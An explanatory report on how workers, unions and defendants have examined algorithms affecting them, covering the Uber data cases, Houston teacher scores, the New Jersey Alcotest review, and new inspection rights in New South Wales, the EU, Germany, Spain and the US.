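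The department agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

Comparable figures for Europe's labour inspectorates are hard to find. In 2022 Spain's inspectorate fined Glovo, a delivery firm that manages its couriers largely through an app, €79 million for treating them as self-employed. But that case was about whether the couriers were employees. To find out whether the app pushed them to ride too fast, an inspector would need to compare its delivery targets with their accidents.

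## What affected people have found when they examined algorithms

Drivers, teachers and people accused of drunk driving have examined software that affected them, with mixed success. None had an inspection right like a British safety representative's, so they used data protection law and the courts. The drivers obtained records about themselves, and the teachers obtained documents and a partial view of the logic behind a score. The people accused of drunk driving obtained source code, the instructions that programmers write, which was hard to get but was not the most revealing kind of access.

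### Drivers ask for their own data

European data protection law lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. If a fully automated decision significantly affects them, they can also ask about the logic behind it. Drivers for Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, used both rights in the Amsterdam courts. The App Drivers & Couriers Union supported them, as did Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data.

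Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* lists three cases, one brought by four drivers Uber had dismissed, one by six drivers who wanted data from Uber, and one by three drivers who wanted data from Ola. In the second case, Uber had accused the drivers of fraud or other harmful activity and closed their accounts. When they asked for more information, Uber sent only a general description of the personal data involved, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023).

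The first rulings, in 2021, gave the drivers part of what they wanted. The district court ordered Uber to hand over data it had used to suspend two drivers, such as anonymised trip ratings, according to Vice's *Landmark ruling forces Uber to share data with drivers in the Netherlands*. But the court did not accept that Uber had suspended them without any human input. In the Ola case, it found that a fully automated system had deducted money from one driver's earnings, according to LatestLaws.

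The drivers did better on appeal in April 2023, when the court granted most of the requests and refused one driver's, as the legal scholar Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. Companies have to disclose which factors influenced an automated decision and roughly how much, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons, and they can't withhold everything as a trade secret. The court counted assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores" as automated decisions.

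In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision requiring it to give the dismissed drivers information. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

Under the appeal ruling, the right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions, although Metikoš notes that Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. If the warehouse picker's manager genuinely considers the software's recommendation before dismissing her, she can't use this right to find out how the software arrived at that recommendation. She would have to rely on Article 86 of the EU's AI Act instead.

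In 2020 a French human rights association complained to CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch authority, working with CNIL, fined Uber almost €825 million for taking automated decisions about drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). From 2018 to 2022, Uber's systems had automatically closed the accounts of drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

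The fine came six years after the complaint and four years after the end of the period it covers. A different public body may have acted sooner. Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of “gig workers”* credits Worker Info Exchange's research and litigation with getting Transport for London, which licenses the city's drivers, to stop automatically revoking the licences of drivers whom facial recognition or location checks had flagged for sharing an account. The fund paid for some of this work, so it has a reason to see it as a success.

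### What 258 drivers' records showed

The drivers learned more from their raw trip records than from any explanation. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) pooled the records of 258 UK drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had authorised Worker Info Exchange to request their data. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files for each driver, which needed a lot of cleaning before use. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange for two years, and a session with 15 drivers helped them choose what to measure.

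Uber used to set UK fares by time and distance and keep a fixed share, most recently 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber bars them from asking. But Uber's replies to data requests still included the fare. Binns and colleagues used timestamps to match fares to payments and calculated Uber's cut.

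Many drivers suspected that Uber was taking more than 25% of fares. One had found that a passenger paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Uber said that its cut, averaged over a week, had been stable for years. The records partly supported both sides. Uber's mean cut was still 25% after the change, but the median had risen to 29%. On some trips Uber took more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

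Uber also took a larger share of higher fares, so the average of its percentage cuts can understate its share of total fares. For example, if it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's revenue per driver hour, after paying the driver, averaged £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 and rose by 38% to £11.70 after the change.

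Uber drivers' average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation. These figures count the time drivers spend waiting for a job, as a UK employment tribunal did. Uber leaves out waiting time, and by its definition pay fell only from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss seems to have come from longer waits. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

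None of this proves that dynamic pricing lowered anyone's pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers were also changing. Several drivers blamed a recruitment drive for the longer waits. The 258 volunteers came from about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers who already had problems with Uber may have been more likely to sign up. Uber also calculates its cut differently, by subtracting passengers' discounts and some fees.

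Since around the end of 2024, Uber has shown drivers its average weekly cut, but not its cut on each trip. On 2 September 2026, an affiliate of Worker Info Exchange began a collective claim against Uber in Amsterdam. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, cites a preliminary estimate by the economic consultancy Oxera, based on data that drivers had requested. In the UK data, 66.7% of drivers lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48% earned less per hour. The claimant commissioned these estimates, and Uber categorically rejects the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

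### Why one worker cannot see the pattern

A driver with only her own records might notice that her pay had fallen but could not tell whether other drivers' pay had also fallen. Rare events such as dismissals are even harder to judge from one person's experience. Suppose software recommends which warehouse pickers to dismiss, and in a year 4% of younger pickers and 6% of older pickers lose their jobs. An older picker who is dismissed learns almost nothing about this difference from her own case, because some older pickers would be dismissed at either rate.

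A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to tell two rates apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two dismissal rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the true rates are equal. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. For rates of 4% and 6%:

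n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,860

The union would therefore need records for about 1,860 younger and 1,860 older pickers. It would expect roughly 74 dismissals in the first group and 112 in the second. In a single warehouse with 150 people in each group, it would expect six and nine, a difference luck could easily produce. A test there would detect the real gap only about one time in eight. Records from 13 warehouses of that size would cover enough people.

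Larger gaps are much easier to detect, because the number of people needed falls with the square of the gap. If the rates were 4% and 12%, fewer than 180 people in each group would be enough.

Detecting a change in pay can take even fewer people, because each driver's pay can be compared before and after the change. If pay had been as likely to rise as to fall, about 57 of the 114 Uber drivers would have earned less after dynamic pricing began. In fact 93 did, far more than chance alone would explain if each driver's pay moved independently. Their pay was not entirely independent, though, because a fall in demand would affect many drivers at once.

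A union can't calculate a dismissal rate from pooled records unless they include people who kept their jobs. Volunteers may also differ from workers who don't share their records. An employer's own files would avoid both problems by covering the whole workforce, so a representative could calculate the rate more reliably by inspecting them than by recruiting volunteers.

A clear difference would still not prove that the software treats older pickers unfairly. Older pickers might do different tasks or work different shifts. Comparing only pickers who do the same tasks on the same shifts would divide the records into smaller groups, so the comparison would need records from even more people.

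### Teachers and a score nobody could check

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district judged teachers partly by a score that estimated how much they had improved their pupils' test results. SAS, a private software company, calculated the scores and withheld its method as a trade secret, even from the district. The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union with more than 6,100 members, sued in 2014 along with individual teachers.

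The teachers already had general descriptions of the method and lists of the pupils linked to their scores. The lawsuit gave their expert much more access to the computer code than a teacher would have, but the expert still could not reproduce the scores, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). The school district conceded that teachers would not be able to reproduce them either. It had never verified or audited the scores.

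Teachers' scores depended on each other because the software compared each teacher's pupils with pupils across the state. A teacher therefore could not check her own score without the data behind everyone else's, and correcting an error in one teacher's data could change the scores of others. The district told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score because it would have to pay for the entire analysis again.

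Small errors could matter because the system put teachers into categories. A teacher with −2.01 on the final index got the lowest rating, while one with −1.99 got the next rating up. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between the two scores.

The teachers showed that they had no way to check whether their scores were wrong. That was enough for the judge to let their claim about unfair procedure go ahead, even though they had not shown that any particular score was wrong. The judge rejected their broader claims, including the argument that using the scores was irrational. One of their own experts had accepted that there was "pretty good evidence" linking the scores to teachers' effect on test results.

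There was more information in ordinary documents than in the code about how the district used the scores. The district maintained that it did not dismiss teachers solely because of low scores. But its records included a target of keeping no more than 15% of teachers rated ineffective, as defined by these scores. The union's president used the district's documents to identify 12 members who faced termination over low scores. All of them resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any formal proceedings. However, the district was well short of its target, as only 20% to 25% of "ineffective" teachers left each year.

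The district settled in October 2017. According to the AFT, the Houston teachers' national union, it agreed to restrict its use of such scores, set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals and pay $237,000 towards legal costs. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports instead that the district promised to stop using the system. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, so it is hard to tell how much the ruling changed.

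### Defendants and the source code of a breath test

Twenty people charged with drunk driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest, a machine that estimates blood alcohol from breath. Its manufacturer, Draeger, at first refused to disclose the source code. A retired judge whom the New Jersey Supreme Court had appointed to hear the evidence found the machine reliable without the code. The court then sent the case back so that the defendants could examine the code, with safeguards for Draeger's secrets. Draeger and the defendants each chose a software firm to review it. The court's opinion, *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), describes the results. The code stage took about six months, and the case was before the court for more than two years.

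The Alcotest takes two breath samples and measures each with both infrared light and a fuel cell, which produces a current when it reacts with alcohol. If the four readings are too far apart, it requires a third sample. It then reports the lowest acceptable reading.

The defendants' expert reported thousands of programming errors. The court regarded most of these as questions of style or theory and concentrated on four issues.

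| Issue | What the software did | How it emerged | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Tried to store six readings in space for four, so it could miss the lowest and report a higher one | Draeger's expert found it | A real error; the State had to recalculate every pending result with three samples |
| Fuel cell adjustment | Raised some readings to allow for ageing fuel cells | Draeger's programmer revealed it in testimony | Sound, but the State had to recalibrate machines twice a year instead of once |
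| Weighted averaging | Gave more weight to the later part of a breath | The code review found it | Sound |
| Disabled error detection | Failed to shut the machine down after a catastrophic error | It came up in the code stage | The State had to restore it, but past results were unaffected |

Only the buffer overflow could make the machine report a wrong result, and the expert for the manufacturer, Draeger, identified it. The defendants still deserve some of the credit, because the expert would probably not have been looking for errors without their challenge. Neither side's reviewers noticed the fuel cell adjustment. They learned of it because the retired judge called the programmer to testify, which suggests that a right to question developers may be as valuable as a right to read their code.

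A deliberate setting was more troubling. After an earlier court ruling misstated how far apart the readings could be, the State had Draeger double the permitted range. A comparison of test results showed that third samples had almost disappeared in the county that used the new setting. The change also made the buffer overflow less likely to show up, because that error could occur only when someone gave a third sample.

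For example, the court considered readings of 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, which average 0.086, in a state where the legal limit is 0.08. The second reading falls outside the proper range of 0.081 to 0.091, but the wider setting accepted readings from about 0.077 to 0.095, so the machine would have treated the test as valid. The court ruled that prosecutors could not use results like these to prove that someone was over the limit.

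The court found the Alcotest reliable overall once the State had made the corrections. It also required each printed result to identify the software version and ordered the State to give detailed notice of future changes.

The next major problem with the breath-testing machines was in how people maintained them, so the code review could not have prevented it. In 2016 prosecutors charged a police coordinator with skipping a temperature check during calibration and falsely certifying that he had done it. The charges put the breath tests of 20,667 people in doubt. In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that results from machines calibrated without the check were inadmissible.

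Routine documents helped another defendant. After the 2008 ruling, prosecutors had to produce calibration records and certificates for the test solutions. In *State v. Kuropchak*, the State conceded that one certificate was for a different batch of solution from the one used in the defendant's test. The New Jersey Supreme Court found that the trial judge should not have admitted the breath results without the required documents.

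### Systems that learn from data

People wrote the Alcotest's rules, so a careful reader of its code could in principle find each one. The code for a large learned model mainly sets out how to train and run it, and the model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Such a model might offer fewer jobs to drivers who refuse them, even though no line of code contains that rule. Code can still reveal mistakes in the ordinary software around the model, such as a pay calculation that drops a payment, but it reveals little about what the model has learned.

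Running tests is a more direct way to find out. Tests were useful even for the Alcotest, which the court trusted partly because it had correctly measured solutions of known strength. An inspector could test a learned model by submitting the same case twice with only one detail changed.

Some Uber drivers suspected that turning down a job made the app offer them fewer jobs afterwards. Binns and colleagues found that drivers whose pay held up after dynamic pricing began tended to accept more jobs, but the difference was small and could have come from the kinds of job each driver received. To test this, an inspector who could run Uber's system might create thousands of pairs of simulated drivers, identical except for their acceptance rates, and compare the offers.

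The invented drivers in such a test may not resemble real ones. Some models also give different answers to the same question, so the inspector would have to repeat each test. The company could provide a different model from the one drivers use, so the inspector should check the test answers against the system's logs from ordinary working days.

Frequent updates make inspection harder. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* records that when New Jersey replaced the Alcotest with a newer device, the State asked the court to consider that one too. A company can retrain a model far more often than a police force replaces its machines. Inspectors would need to know which version made each decision and be able to run that version later.

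Outcome records show what a system did to people, and they can reveal a lot about it without access to its code. Binns and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict an Uber trip's pay from more than 60 facts about the trip, such as its distance and the time of day. A model trained on trips from 2023 accounted for about 86% of the variation in that year's pay. Much of this must be because longer trips pay more, but outsiders can still compare individual payments with the model's predictions.

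Records can mislead too, especially if the company changes how it keeps them. A model trained on Uber trips from 2022 failed completely to predict 2023 pay, which Binns and colleagues attribute largely to dynamic pricing. But models trained on trips from 2016 and 2017 did fairly well, accounting for 68% and 79% of the variation in 2023 pay, so dynamic pricing alone seems unlikely to explain the failure. Uber changed the meaning of some of its data fields in February 2022, which may be part of the reason.

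The right kind of access depends on the harm that people suspect:

| What people can examine | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One person's data | A mistake about that person, such as a wrong rating | Patterns across a group |
| Pooled outcome records | Differences between groups and changes over time, such as Uber's higher median cut | Why the differences exist |
| Policies and internal documents | How managers use the output, such as Houston's target for removing teachers | Errors in the calculation |
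| Source code | Programming errors, such as the buffer overflow | What a learned model does, and careless use |
| Maintenance and calibration records | Faults in how people run the system, such as skipped checks | Faults in the design |
| Test runs | How the system responds when one detail changes | What people do with the output |

If pooled records linked the picker's pace to back injuries, test runs could show whether the software sets a faster pace for some workers than for others. The source code would probably be the last thing to inspect.

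### Which cases come to light

These cases can't show how often algorithms harm people, because each began when somebody suspected a problem and had enough support to pursue it. The Digital Freedom Fund granted Worker Info Exchange about €187,000. According to Litigation Finance Insider, a commercial funder, Innsworth Capital, agreed to finance the later claim against Uber. Commercial funders prefer cases that look likely to win.

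Publicity also affects which findings people hear about. Suppose unions carry out 100 inspections, of which 10 find a serious fault and 90 find nothing. If eight of the 10 become public but only four of the 90 do, two thirds of the public cases found a serious fault, compared with a tenth of all inspections.

A list of successful inspections can also understate how much harm algorithms do, because it leaves out the harms nobody found. A company with something to hide has more reason to refuse access, and people may never suspect the software that harms them. Houston's teachers could not have found wrong scores even if there had been many.

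The cases show that affected people can sometimes find things that a company has not told them. In the best example, Uber drivers who could no longer see passengers' fares recovered them through data requests. An inspection can also largely clear a system. In the Alcotest case, the court rejected most of the defendants' criticisms after an unusually thorough review, and prosecutors could go on using the machine.

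Inspections on a fixed schedule would better show how common serious faults are than inspections prompted by suspicion. British safety representatives can carry out routine inspections without suspecting a problem, so many of those inspections probably find none. If representatives could examine workplace software in the same way and had to record every result, researchers could at least count how often they found something wrong.

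## New legal rights for workers to examine AI at work

In February 2026, New South Wales passed a law that will let union officials require a business to help them examine its software. Officials cannot use this power until SafeWork NSW, the state's safety regulator, issues guidelines on how to use it. New South Wales was the first Australian state to specifically regulate safety risks from AI at work, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. European laws give workers' representatives information about algorithms, and sometimes an expert to interpret it, but the representatives still depend largely on what the company tells them.

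### What counts as a digital work system

The Digital Work Systems Act 2026 amends the state's main workplace safety law. It defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. The original bill also listed "software". Parliament removed the word to try to address concerns that it would cover email and messaging, Mallesons reports.

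Removing it may not have achieved much. Email programs use algorithms to filter spam, and a spreadsheet formula that adds up someone's hours is arguably an algorithm too. The definition's breadth matters more for inspection than for safety duties, because businesses already had to control risks from any source. The definition helps decide which systems a union official can ask to see.

The Act adds two duties to keep workers safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". One covers any use of a digital work system, and the other covers using one to allocate work. When a business allocates work this way, it must also consider whether doing so creates any of these risks:

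- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable measures of performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

The warehouse picker's pace target could fall under either of the first two. The Act doesn't define "excessive" or "unreasonable", so her union would need other evidence that the pace was too fast, such as injury records or the employer's own research.

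The duties apply to anyone "conducting a business or undertaking", not only employers, so a delivery company can owe them to riders it directs through an app but does not employ. The NSW Government's *Putting Safety First in the Digital Age* justifies the law partly by citing more than 366 incidents involving food delivery riders, including seven deaths in the state. It doesn't give the period covered or the number of incidents that were related to an app's instructions.

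According to Mallesons, many commentators think the existing safety duty already covered all of this. The state's treasurer said the bill would put the matter "beyond doubt". The Australian Institute of Health and Safety, a professional body, objects to singling out the technology at all. Its chair argues in HRD's *NSW's digital work laws spark fierce battle over AI* that an unachievable target tires a driver just as much whether a manager or an algorithm set it. The hazard is the same, but the evidence may be harder to get when an algorithm set the target. An investigator can ask a manager why he chose a target, but the reasons for an algorithm's target may exist only inside a system the investigator can't open.

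### What the inspection power adds

Entry permit holders are union officials licensed by the state's Industrial Relations Commission to enter workplaces. They could already inspect any "work system" relevant to a suspected breach of safety law, and SafeWork NSW says this right covers digital systems. The Act also lets them require the business to give "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect those digital systems.

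That help could make a great difference. An official can see a missing machine guard by walking up to the machine, but to inspect a rostering system they need a password and someone who knows where the settings are stored. With only the older right, the official might not get past the login screen. Once the new power begins, a company that refuses to help without a reasonable excuse will face a fine of up to A$66,770, and an individual up to A$13,310, according to Mallesons.

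When the minister, Sophie Cotsis, introduced the original bill in 2025, she gave examples of what officials could inspect. Mondaq's *Use of AI and automation in the workplace to be regulated* lists them as code or algorithms, performance metrics, records, data logs and audit trails. The picker's union could ask for the pace settings before and after the back injuries began, and for the pick rates of everyone on the shift, without having to recruit volunteers as the Uber drivers did.

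The Act doesn't define "reasonable assistance". Greenwood (2026), writing for the employers' group Business NSW in *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, argues that it has to mean more than creating a password for the official, because someone with a login could open unrelated files. Officials may also want more than a password, because an unfamiliar system is hard to use without someone to explain it. It is also unclear whether "inspect" includes running tests on the system.

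The new provisions don't give officials a right to bring their own data specialist, so officials would have to rely on their own knowledge and on help from the business they are investigating. That business has an interest in showing them as little as possible.

The business may not understand the system either. The law firm Holding Redlich expects businesses to rely on their software suppliers to help assess the risks, and they may need the same help with an inspection. The power is aimed at the business using the system on its workers, so a developer elsewhere could decline to explain how its model sets the pace of work. A careful buyer could require the developer, in the contract, to help with inspections.

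Officials also need to suspect a breach before they can inspect, whereas a British safety representative can make a routine inspection every three months. Lander & Rogers' *NSW's new digital work systems laws* (2026) warns employers that officials may have a low threshold for suspicion. But the requirement could easily be too strict for some harms. The picker can point to a fast pace and several workers with back problems, but nobody in the warehouse would have much reason to suspect that the software was recommending older pickers for dismissal slightly more often than younger ones.

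### Notice, exemptions and disputes

Officials will have to give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice before they enter a workplace to use the power. The lower house passed NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) without this requirement. The upper house added it a week later, and the opposition took credit for the change in *Minns Labor Government grant unions access to businesses' digital systems* (Sloane, Singh and James, 2026).

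An official who suspects an ordinary safety breach can generally enter without warning. In *NSW Government gives unions new digital power to access every workplace*, the Business Council of Australia defends the extra notice as the minimum a business needs to protect private and irrelevant data. But a business could also use those two days to lower a pace target before the official arrives. A history of the settings would therefore be more useful to the official than the current ones, but the Act's new duties don't include keeping one.

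A business doesn't have to help if doing so would break another state or federal law. Existing penalties for misusing information from an inspection still apply, as L&E Global (2026) notes. Unlike British law, the Act has no exception for information whose disclosure would substantially injure a business or its supplier. A secrecy clause in a software contract is not a law, but a business might argue that it is a reasonable excuse for not helping. Mallesons advises employers to take such clauses into account when deciding what access is reasonable.

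If the two sides disagree about entry, either can call in a SafeWork inspector, or the Industrial Relations Commission can deal with the dispute as it sees fit. A British representative whose employer refuses to hand over a document can't take the matter to a similar tribunal.

### Why the power has not started

The bill passed parliament on 12 February 2026 and became law on 18 February, according to NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025). Only the provisions that let SafeWork NSW prepare the guidelines took effect then. The new safety duties and the inspection power are not yet in force.

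In June, SafeWork NSW was still describing three rounds of consultation, two with selected groups and a final four-to-six-week round with the public. It doesn't appear to have issued the guidelines since. The power can't begin until at least a month after SafeWork NSW issues them, so even if a draft came out in early December, the power couldn't start before February 2027.

The guidelines will largely determine how strong the right is, because the power is subject to them. SafeWork NSW can issue interim guidelines, or guidelines that cover only some kinds of worker or workplace. The government has promised specialised guidelines for food delivery, so riders could get a usable right before warehouse pickers do.

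It is less clear what officials can do where no guidelines apply. Mallesons says they can't enter a workplace to inspect its digital systems until guidelines cover it. This is hard to reconcile with SafeWork NSW's view that the older right already includes those systems. Most likely, officials can still inspect the systems but can't demand help.

The Act also requires the minister to review the changes after 12 months and report to parliament within 18 months, including on any adverse outcomes. If officials have carried out only a handful of inspections by then, the review will have little evidence to assess. The minister must carry out a second review if Australia's national model safety laws come to cover the same matters. A review of those model laws in October 2026 called for a national strategy on AI at work, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace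 risks* (2026), a statement from the Australian union federation, ACTU. A strategy alone would not trigger the second state review, which depends on the content of the model laws.

The power may not last long enough for any of this to matter, because the opposition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins the next state election, due in March 2027.

### Whether union officials or state inspectors should hold the power

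Business groups mainly object to who would inspect the systems. Business NSW asked the government in *HEAVY‑HANDED AI RULES SET TO SLUG NSW BUSINESS* (2026) to give the power only to SafeWork inspectors, and pointed out that the state had just appointed 51 new ones. It put their cost at A$127 million, although the government describes a similar sum as funding for a wider workplace safety package.

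The Business Council of Australia says the Act gives unions access to emails, payroll and personnel files, health records and customer databases. A system could contain all of these, but an official is entitled to inspect it only if it is relevant to a suspected breach. In practice, though, it is hard to separate what the official is entitled to see from everything else in the system. Greenwood gives the example of builders who run their whole business through one portal. An official checking how the portal allocates work might also see the builder's profit margin on wages, or that an expensive concrete pour is due the next morning, and both would be very useful to a union in a pay dispute.

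Unions reply that the power extends an old right to a new kind of hazard. If software sets a dangerous work rate, they argue, a right to inspect the factory floor is no longer enough. Mark Morey, the secretary of Unions NSW, called the business groups' claims "hyperbolic" and said that companies using the tools responsibly had "nothing to fear". But a responsible builder could still lose out if a union learned its margins. The Policymaker's *Digitisation, not dehumanisation* makes a better case by stressing that the power applies only to safety concerns and is subject to the guidelines.

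Both sides cite polls. The Business Council's poll of 1,021 workers and voters found that 75% were concerned about data breaches and the exposure of personal information, and that only 5% thought unions should investigate workplace technology. Unions NSW cited a poll of 1,507 workers in which 69% wanted tougher regulation of AI at work, according to HRD. These results are compatible, since people can want stricter rules but prefer that someone other than a union enforce them. The 5% figure is hard to interpret without knowing the other answer options.

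The stronger argument for state inspectors is that they have no pay claim to pursue and are already well placed to compare one business with another. But there are very few of them. Holding Redlich reports that SafeWork NSW has committed to hiring about 20 specialists in psychological hazards whose work will include digital systems. Business NSW says the law affects "hundreds of thousands" of businesses. Even with only 200,000 businesses, each specialist would be responsible for 10,000.

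Unions can't visit most of those businesses either, but their members can tell them which ones to look at. The state could get some of that benefit without creating the new power by requiring inspectors to respond to union reports, roughly as Sweden does. Parliament didn't choose that option, and the 20–17 vote that HRD reports suggests the choice was divisive.

### The EU's rules for platform work

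The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through digital platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company by itself, so if a country is late, its platform workers have to rely on whatever rights its existing law gives them.

Under Article 9, a platform has to tell workers and their representatives which automated systems it uses to monitor workers or make decisions about them. For systems that make decisions, it must also disclose the main factors considered, how much weight each has, and how a worker's behaviour affects the result. Representatives are entitled to comprehensive information before the platform introduces a system, before it makes important changes, and whenever they ask. Workers can also take the data their work generates,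 including their ratings, to another service, which should make it easier to pool records as the Uber drivers did.

The directive goes beyond disclosure in two ways. Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years and to involve workers' representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or stop using it where necessary. Article 12 requires platforms to assess whether their systems put employed workers at risk of accidents, stress or physical strain, and bars them from using systems that put undue pressure on those workers.

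Unlike the New South Wales law, Article 13 lets representatives choose an expert if they need help examining the matter and forming an opinion. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, provided the cost is proportionate. A union could, for example, hire a statistician to question a platform's explanation of how it sets pay.

However, the expert has no right under Article 13 to log in to the platform's systems, and instead assesses the platform's description of the algorithm. A court or competent authority can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material, but only in proceedings under the directive. The consultation rights, including the right to an expert, apply only to platform workers with an employment relationship. Self-employed couriers get much of the information but can't make the platform pay for someone to interpret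 it.

### Works councils in Germany and Spain

German employees can elect a works council, which represents everyone in the workplace whether or not they belong to a union. The Works Constitution Act lets the council call in an expert when its work requires one. Since June 2021, the Act has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so employers can no longer argue that the council could do this without help. The council and the employer still have to agree on the expert and the cost, which the employer pays.

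Employers in Germany also need the council's agreement before they introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, a power that may be more useful to the council than inspection. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Pace software that records each worker's pick rate would almost certainly need the council's agreement. The council could refuse until the employer demonstrates the system or promises regular access to the results. This gives the council influence before anyone gets hurt, while an entry permit holder in New South Wales has to wait until there is a suspected breach.

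The power depends on whether the employer can monitor people through the technology. In January 2024, a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The company couldn't see what employees did in those accounts, so the court did not regard the tool as a way for the employer to monitor them.

Since August 2021, companies in Spain have had to tell worker representatives about the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms or AI systems that affect decisions about working conditions, hiring or keeping a job. Parliament passed the rule as part of a law on delivery riders, but it applies in every industry. The picker's representatives could ask how the software sets her pace even if they did not suspect a breach.

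They would have to take the answer largely on trust, though, because the Spanish provision entitles them to information about the system but doesn't provide for testing it or for an expert paid for by the company. That information may also reveal little about a system that learns from data. A company could accurately report that the software uses experience, past pick rates and the number of orders, and still not know that it sets faster targets for some groups of workers.

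### What the EU's AI Act gives workers

The AI Act adds little to these powers. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban could apply to a call centre that scores how cheerful its staff sound, but it gives workers no power to check whether their employer uses such a system.

The EU AI Act's duty to give notice and its right to an explanation apply only to high-risk systems, which include many that monitor performance or allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. Employers don't have to give notice until 2 December 2027, and the right to an explanation will be of little practical use to most workers before then.

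A picker in Germany or Spain therefore already has more power under national law than the AI Act will give her a year from now, and the Act leaves that power in place.

### Union contracts in the United States

American workers have no comparable federal law on AI at work, so unions have tried to negotiate rights through contracts. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with film and television studios required a studio to tell a writer if any material it provided was AI-generated. The studios also agreed to meet the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss how they were using generative AI. Neither clause gave writers access to the studios' systems.

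Unions can sometimes get further with ordinary labour law. An employer must give a union information relevant to bargaining or a grievance, which could include the rules behind a pace target. The Supreme Court limited this duty in *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979). Workers had failed an aptitude test for promotion, and their union wanted the questions and everyone's scores. The company offered to hand the test to a psychologist instead. The Court held that the company did not have to give the test directly to the union, or release individual scores without the workers' consent. An algorithm that ranks candidates for promotion raises much the same problem.

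*NLRB v. Holyoke Water Power* (1985) is closer to a right of inspection. A federal appeals court upheld an order letting a union send its own industrial hygienist into a power plant to measure noise. The labour board had weighed the union's need for the measurements against the company's property rights. A union might use the same reasoning to argue that its expert should be able to test pace software, but unlike measuring noise, testing software could expose a supplier's trade secrets or other workers' data. The argument would also help only workers whose union has bargaining rights.

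### The rights compared

| | Who may look | At what | On what trigger | With what expert help | True inspection right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New South Wales Act** | Union officials with an entry permit | Digital work systems relevant to the suspected breach | A suspected breach, with 48 hours' to 14 days' notice | Reasonable assistance from the business | **Yes**, once the power begins |
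| **EU Platform Work Directive** | Workers' representatives; workers get some of the information | Descriptions of automated systems, their main factors and evaluations of their effects | A new or changed system, or a request | An expert for employed workers' representatives; larger platforms pay | No |
| **Germany** | Works councils | Information and documents the council needs for its work | Planned or existing use of AI | An expert, whom the employer pays once the two sides agree terms | No, but a council can bargain for access before it agrees to monitoring technology |
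| **Spain** | Worker representatives | Parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect work | No suspected breach needed | None in the disclosure rule | No |
| **EU AI Act** | Workers and their representatives get notice; individuals can ask for explanations | The fact that a high-risk system is in use, and its role in a significant decision | Planned use, or a decision about the worker | None in these provisions | No |
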